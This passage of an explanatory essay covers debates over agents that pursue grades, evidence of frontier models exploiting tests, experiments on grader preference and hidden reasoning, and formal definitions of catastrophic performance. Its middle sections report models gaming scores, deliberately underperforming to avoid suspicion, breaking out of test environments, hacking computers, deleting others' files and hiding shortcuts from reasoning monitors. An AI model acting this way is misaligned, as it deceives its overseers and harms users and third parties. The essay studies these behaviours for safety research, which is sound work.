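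Shah also objected that Turner had imagined a weak grader that sees only the finished plan. A better grader would also see the reasoning behind the plan and perhaps the model's whole training history. It would reject any plan that made the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Trainers who want to instil values need much of this oversight anyway, because without it they would reward the pictures of diamonds.

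Another participant defended Turner by counting the things that have to go right. An agent that pursues grades is safe only if the grader has no errors the agent can exploit and training has aimed the agent at that grader. If the agent has acquired values instead, the only requirement is that training makes it pursue the right thing. Shah had already answered a similar point by saying that two small discrepancies can be better than one large one.

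Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether considering few plans makes an agent safer. Turner's agent considers only a handful of plans that its values suggest and never searches the whole space. Shah thought the small number did not provide safety by itself, because it matters where the plans came from. The cap on best-of-n supports Shah, because it is relative to the distribution the plans are drawn from. If training has changed that distribution to produce high-scoring plans, even three plans may well include one that the trusted distribution would almost never produce.

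Steven Byrnes, also an AI safety researcher, thought Turner was really criticising simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. He argued that a grader that compares each plan with a billion remembered patterns could lose a few of them and still work, much like Turner's imperfect values. Byrnes also argued that acquired values only hide the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the agent's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The programmer may then see an exploit where the agent sees a brilliant way to make diamonds. After further discussion, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added that his criticism applies only when the grade is the main or only thing the agent pursues.

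One part of Turner's distinction survives these replies. An agent that pursues a grade has a reason to look for the grader's errors, while an agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to make them more wrong. Shah and Byrnes give good reasons to doubt that this makes the second agent safe. None of the three could show by argument which kind of agent training produces, and in 2022 there was little evidence about large models.

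### Frontier models that exploit their tests

Plenty of evidence now shows that models exploit errors in their scoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found models from several developers getting impossibly high scores by using bugs in its scoring code or by subverting the set-up of a task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models' answers showed they could tell users didn't want this, and that they disavowed such strategies when asked, so ignorance of the intended task can't explain the behaviour.

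Some exploits take effort. Højmark and colleagues report that, in METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. They also describe a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

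A model can also find an exploit without any sign of planning. *Steering RL Training* rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems but left it able to overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it on examples of using it. In every observed run, it was overwriting the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it later did so in 79 per cent of evaluations. Trial and error is enough to explain this. Once a few attempts had overwritten the function and received full marks, training made such attempts more common.

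Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The safety firm Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times, and counted as cheating any shortcut that fooled the scoring or crossed a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

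The rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's scenarios, according to InternetUA. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5 on another set of environments, which tempt models to cheat. In one of these environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

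The drop from 34 to 7 per cent suggests that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it has reason to think someone is measuring cheating. If so, the model may cheat more elsewhere than its low rate in a recognisable test would suggest. But the sentence may also have made it clearer to the model what its users wanted, and a model that cared only about their wishes would then have cheated less too. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment.

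### What models learn from exploitable training

Anthropic has seen such behaviour develop during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

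To see what would happen without such precautions, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model supplied the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other computers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several released models behaved better in the same cybersecurity simulations.

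Coding tricks alone don't easily explain this. A model that had only learned to overwrite test functions would have no particular reason to give advice on weapons just because a grader rewards it. Anthropic describes the result as a strong motivation to achieve high scores. But the experiment used only environments with known weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how much of this motivation ordinary training produces.

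An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests that what a model learns from a reward also depends on the context. The Decoder reports that, after a model had learned to exploit its rewards, RLHF made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed. Højmark and colleagues say this partly reduces the spread of bad behaviour, apparently because the model no longer learns that it is rewarded for doing what its developers don't want. The reward is the same with or without the permission, so the result supports Turner's view that a reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal.

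### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that pursues the grade whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore create a case where the two goals conflict. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers saying that the grader prefers code in style A and users prefer style B. They train a second copy on documents that say the reverse. If the first copy uses style A more often than the second does, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

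The documents need to describe both the grader's preferences and the users'. If they mentioned only the grader's, a model that wanted to please users might infer that users had the same taste. The prompt doesn't state the preferences, because a capable model may recognise a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of the four coding tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earliest. When the documents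 described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed much less between versions.

In the honesty test, the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

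| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which models could falsify records, showed a similar pattern. An open model that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards preferred the grader's coding style by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised this preference only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5.

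These results count against Turner's expectation that training would not produce agents that pursue grades, at least for reinforcement learning of this kind without safety training. They don't show that such a model pursues only grades. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as a matter of degree that can vary by type of task, and the increase was smaller and less certain in two of their four main coding tests. Siding with a grader is also not quite the same as looking for its errors, since a model that switches to single quotation marks because the grader prefers them hasn't fooled anyone.

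Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not, and does so more as training goes on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so at least some of its reward depended on that representation.

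### A penalty on written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

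Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During the run, solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

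The penalty relied on a proxy for cheating that missed shortcuts the model didn't mention. Those shortcuts went unpenalised, so training made them more common relative to the ones the model mentioned. This is the selection pressure that Shah described. It doesn't require the model to look for errors in the penalty, and it can act even on a model with no aims.

The figures don't show whether the model was trying to hide anything, because they could have come from a model that had worked out that its reasoning was being checked or from one that had merely lost the habit of writing certain words. Written reasoning also becomes weaker evidence about a model's aims once training has acted on it. Google has trained on written reasoning by mistake, and so has Anthropic, which found in spring 2026 that several faulty configurations had let this happen in some of its runs.

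### Evidence that would separate the two pictures

The most direct evidence would come from repeating the experiment with invented documents on released models that have already had safety training. If beliefs about the grader hardly changed their behaviour, it would be more reasonable to base a guarantee on the assumption that they don't search for high scores on their own initiative. The test would have to cover long tasks outside programming, because a model may pursue grades only in settings that resemble its training.

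To help tell whether a model searches for errors or only repeats tricks it has learned, researchers could give it a task it can solve honestly and a grader with a flaw that is unlike any in its training and takes several steps to discover. A model with a few learned tricks would try those or do the task, while a model that pursues the grade would be more likely to investigate how the grader works, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's hidden tests.

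One of Turner's replies suggests another test. Someone who considers many plans because they want a good result would not simply want the highest-rated plan. They might study it out of curiosity without carrying it out, whereas an agent that pursues the rating would use it immediately. Researchers could offer a model an answer that it can see is wrong but that would certainly get full marks if graded, and vary whether the model believes the answer will be graded. If the model uses the answer only when it expects grading, it is probably pursuing marks.

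For the Gemini result, researchers could train a copy of the model to believe that nothing reads its reasoning. If the copy mentioned its shortcuts again, concealment would be the better explanation. If it still didn't mention them, the model would more likely have lost the habit of doing so. Researchers could also measure when such traits appear during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

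Ordinary pre-release tests are a poor substitute for these experiments. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a security exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.

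## What counts as failure

Researchers who disagree about which optimiser to assume may actually disagree about what to compare its results with. A policy can help people despite being far worse than the best one, or do harm despite improving on a poor reference policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues argue that the usual standards of comparison don't suit questions about catastrophe, and propose a different one.

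### Four reference values

In their set-up, a designer decides whether to deploy an agent in an environment that people have already shaped. A policy's value is the expected true reward of everything that follows, with later rewards counting for less. They compare it with four reference values:

- Best-case value is what the best policy achieves if someone chooses it with full knowledge of the environment and the designer's preferences.
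- Worst-case value is what a policy achieves if someone with the same knowledge tries to make true reward as low as possible.
- Baseline value is what happens if the designer deploys no agent and people carry on as before.
- Orthogonal value is the value of a sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, the sequence comes from the simplest such probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

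A policy does harm if its value is below the baseline. But so does a robot that knocks over a vase, so the definition also needs a degree. Performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

value ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal).

When η is 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present world better than an arbitrary one. This includes what people have built and would go on to build, as well as advantages nobody planned, such as air with enough oxygen, which suits people because they evolved to breathe it.

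In an example on a 48-by-48 grid, one square is the best and another is the worst, and people have already moved close to the best one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from improvements people would still make. The orthogonal value is zero because a path unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to pass near the worst square as the best one.

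### One policy on three scales

Suppose the best-case value is 100, the baseline 50, the orthogonal value 0 and the worst-case value −100. A policy worth 45 has a regret of 55. Some researchers divide regret by the distance from best to worst, which gives 27.5 per cent. On the new scale, the policy has fallen 10 per cent of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

| Value | Regret | Share of the way from best to worst | Share of the baseline–orthogonal gap undone |
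|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 22.5% | None (an improvement) |
| 50 (no agent) | 50 | 25% | 0% |
| 45 | 55 | 27.5% | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| −100 | 200 | 100% | 300% |

Regret rises steadily down the table, but that column doesn't show where a policy goes from disappointing to harmful. A policy's regret can also change while its effects stay the same. If a discovery raised the best-case value to 1,000, the policy worth 55 would have a regret of 945, although people would still be better off with it than without it.

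Dividing by the distance to the worst case creates a different problem, because the result depends on how much damage a malicious agent could do. With a worst-case value of −1,000, a policy worth 0 would be only 9 per cent of the way from best to worst, even though it had undone everything. Marklund and colleagues point out that the main worry about misaligned AI is an agent that pursues the wrong goal and does harm as a by-product. They compare this with people cutting down a rainforest, which makes the animals suffer, but much less than if people set out to torture them.

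### A city in Minecraft

An example set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks, is meant to show that the drop from baseline to orthogonal value is "catastrophic". A designer wants a particular city, and a human player has worked on it for a long time before an AI joins in. The game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block.

Apart from the fixed code that every program shares, a program needs only 12 symbols of Python to give every possible world the same probability. A world drawn this way is almost certainly a jumble with no buildings or parks. Another simple distribution always gives a world filled with air. In either case the designer has lost the city. A designer who is terrified of spiders could end up with something worse, such as a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. Twelve symbols are very unlikely to be enough to describe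 either the parks or the spiders, so the orthogonal value should be far below the baseline and far above the worst case.

Random actions would be a poor substitute for this reference value. An agent acting at random in Minecraft would hardly affect the city, but in a more fragile environment it might destroy everything. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues used as the reference value what a very capable agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They later abandoned this definition because it depends on facts about such an agent that are far from obvious. Their theorem on how many bits a safe objective needs still uses the older definition.

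### The standard behind each guarantee

The 2e bound and the bounds for corrupted rewards limit regret against the best policy. Huang and colleagues allow regret to be measured against any policy, so a small regret in their sense may mean only that the system performs almost as well as a mediocre policy.

Some definitions of regret also don't count permanent damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). If regret compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, an agent in Hell counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. They instead define regret by comparing the agent's total reward with a mentor's when both start in the same state and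 each follows its own path.

The KL and correlation bounds instead limit how far true reward can fall below the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this threshold because a definition of reward hacking has to separate mediocre results from bad ones. Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy can be anything, and that a single reference value provides no scale. In the numerical example, a policy worth 55 helps people but fails this test if the reference policy is worth 60, while a policy worth 45 does harm but passes if the reference policy is worth 30. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed comparing with an agent that always lets the human act, which is closer to the baseline.

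The guarantee for quantilisers bounds expected cost without counting benefits, so large benefits cannot offset costs. The definition of catastrophic performance allows such offsetting because it averages over all outcomes. For example, a policy that yields 60 with 95 per cent probability and −100 otherwise is worth 52 on average. This is above the baseline of 50, so the policy is not catastrophic to any degree, despite its 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as the worst case.

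The strictest guarantees concern the total chance of a catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error. The reward at each step is the chance of avoiding one, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all steps. Ordinary guarantees for learning systems require only that the average loss per step approaches zero. If the total loss grows as the square root of the number of steps, the average over a million steps is 0.001, but the total is 1,000, which leaves room for many fatal mistakes. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor it can ask for help. They prove that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking, but possible if the mentor's behaviour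 is learnable and actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones.

An agent can also avoid catastrophes that nobody has defined. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that, with arbitrarily high probability, never causes an unprecedented event, up to a chosen level of complexity. The agent still does at least as well as its mentor.

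### The same words for different failures

Authors use "catastrophic" for very different results. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that the optimised model achieves no more true reward than the original model. If the original model is the baseline, this result is not a catastrophe.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes of strong optimisation. In the first, the proxy stays informative and the true reward reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy stops being informative but the true reward still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the true reward stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The weak case covers a wide range of outcomes, including both a system that ends at 99 and one that ends at −99 when the true reward runs from −100 to 100.

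Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also use the term "η-catastrophic", but for them η is a level of true reward. An objective is η-catastrophic if every optimiser's true reward ends at or below η as its power grows without limit. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, sending one round a bend is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train, and a crash is worth 0. A proxy that scores the first three outcomes correctly but gives the crash a 1 leads every sufficiently strong optimiser to the crash. They prove that in any finite world where no outcome is perfect and some are better than others, an error about a single outcome can be enough to make an objective η-catastrophic.

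### How much optimisation each standard allows

The choice of standard matters even when everyone agrees about the proxy. The table applies five standards to best-of-n in the thousand-answer example. In the second row, each bad answer counts as a harm of 11.1, the amount by which the proxy overrates it. The last row assumes that people without the system would do as well as the reference policy (0.49) and that the orthogonal value is −5.

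| Standard | Most draws allowed |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 uses, a bad answer is no more likely than under the reference policy | 1 |
| Expected harm of at most 0.05 | 4 |
| Lowest regret | 9 |
| No worse than the reference policy | 45 |
| Less than 10% of the baseline–orthogonal gap undone | 100 |

The strictest standard allows no optimisation. The reference policy already has a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one bad answer in 1,000 uses, and best-of-2 raises this to 86 per cent. At the other extreme, a limit on the degree of catastrophe can support a claim that the system won't ruin what people already have, but it is a bad guide to how hard to optimise. With 100 draws, the true reward is about −0.06, much worse than the reward of about 0.8 with nine draws.

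### Priors, programming languages and small worlds

All four reference values are averages over a prior that represents the designer's uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty is about the environment. The rest is about what the designer wants, which the designer could write down exactly with enough time but has not yet. Marklund and colleagues don't use the agent's own beliefs, because those are part of the design being evaluated. But two designers with different priors could still disagree about whether the same agent is catastrophic. The definition also averages over the agents that a design process might produce, whereas a developer about to release one finished agent needs to know whether that particular agent is catastrophic.

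The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language, since a distribution that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. If someone invented a language in which the designer's ideal city had the shortest description, the orthogonal value could be as high as the best case, and the definition would be meaningless. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results. They prove that, in any language, a simple distribution can give only a tiny probability to any one sufficiently complex state. But the language determines which states are complex, and they leave open why desirable states should be complex in the languages people use.

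A more practical weakness is that, in small worlds, the definition can count minor harm as catastrophic. Suppose a human operator would let both trains go straight, for a baseline of 0.9, and the simplest distribution picks one of the four switch settings at random, for an orthogonal value of 0.5. An agent that sends the wrong train round the bend achieves 0.4, which is fully catastrophic by the definition, although the agent has only delayed a train. The definition makes sense when nearly all possible arrangements of the world are worthless, as in Minecraft. Marklund and colleagues concede that the drop in their own grid example is not intuitively catastrophic.

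### Estimating the two new values

Mistakes about the baseline matter more than mistakes about the orthogonal value. If the orthogonal value in the numerical example were −50 instead of 0, the policy worth 45 would undo 5 per cent of the gap instead of 10, but would still be harmful. If the baseline were 44 instead of 50, the same policy would be an improvement.

For a narrow task, developers could estimate the baseline by having some people work without the agent. This gets harder once everyone relies on AI. For decisions that affect a whole society, the baseline is a forecast of what would have happened without the agent, and a pessimistic forecast makes almost any agent look acceptable.

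Existing measurements often leave out the baseline of having no model. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the starting model's average was zero, so their curves show when optimisation has lost its gains, but not whether people would have been better off without a model.

### Malicious users

Worst-case value is sometimes the right standard. A person who uses an AI system to attack a hospital wants the harm, and a capable system that obeys will look for effective ways to cause it. A bug that reversed the sign of the reward could have the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues do not count optimising a reversed reward as reward hacking, because the negative of the true reward is not a reasonable proxy for it. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players out of their analysis but warn that AI systems will meet them in practice.

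An average over all users can hide misuse. If one user in 10,000 causes an outcome worth −100 and everyone else gets 60, the average is 59.98, which is still above a baseline of 50. Developers therefore need a separate claim about misuse, and its natural baseline is what the same person could do without the system. If an attacker could already cause an outcome worth −80 and causes one worth −100 with the system, the system has added 20 to the harm.

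The 2e bound and the quantiliser's guarantee assume that errors could be in the worst possible places, because nobody knows where the errors are. That assumption makes sense even if no one involved wants to do harm.

A guarantee against misuse has to hold for every prompt. A KL budget averaged over prompts can allow a very large change on a few of them. A user who wants to cause harm will look for those prompts, and so does part of the optimiser's search.
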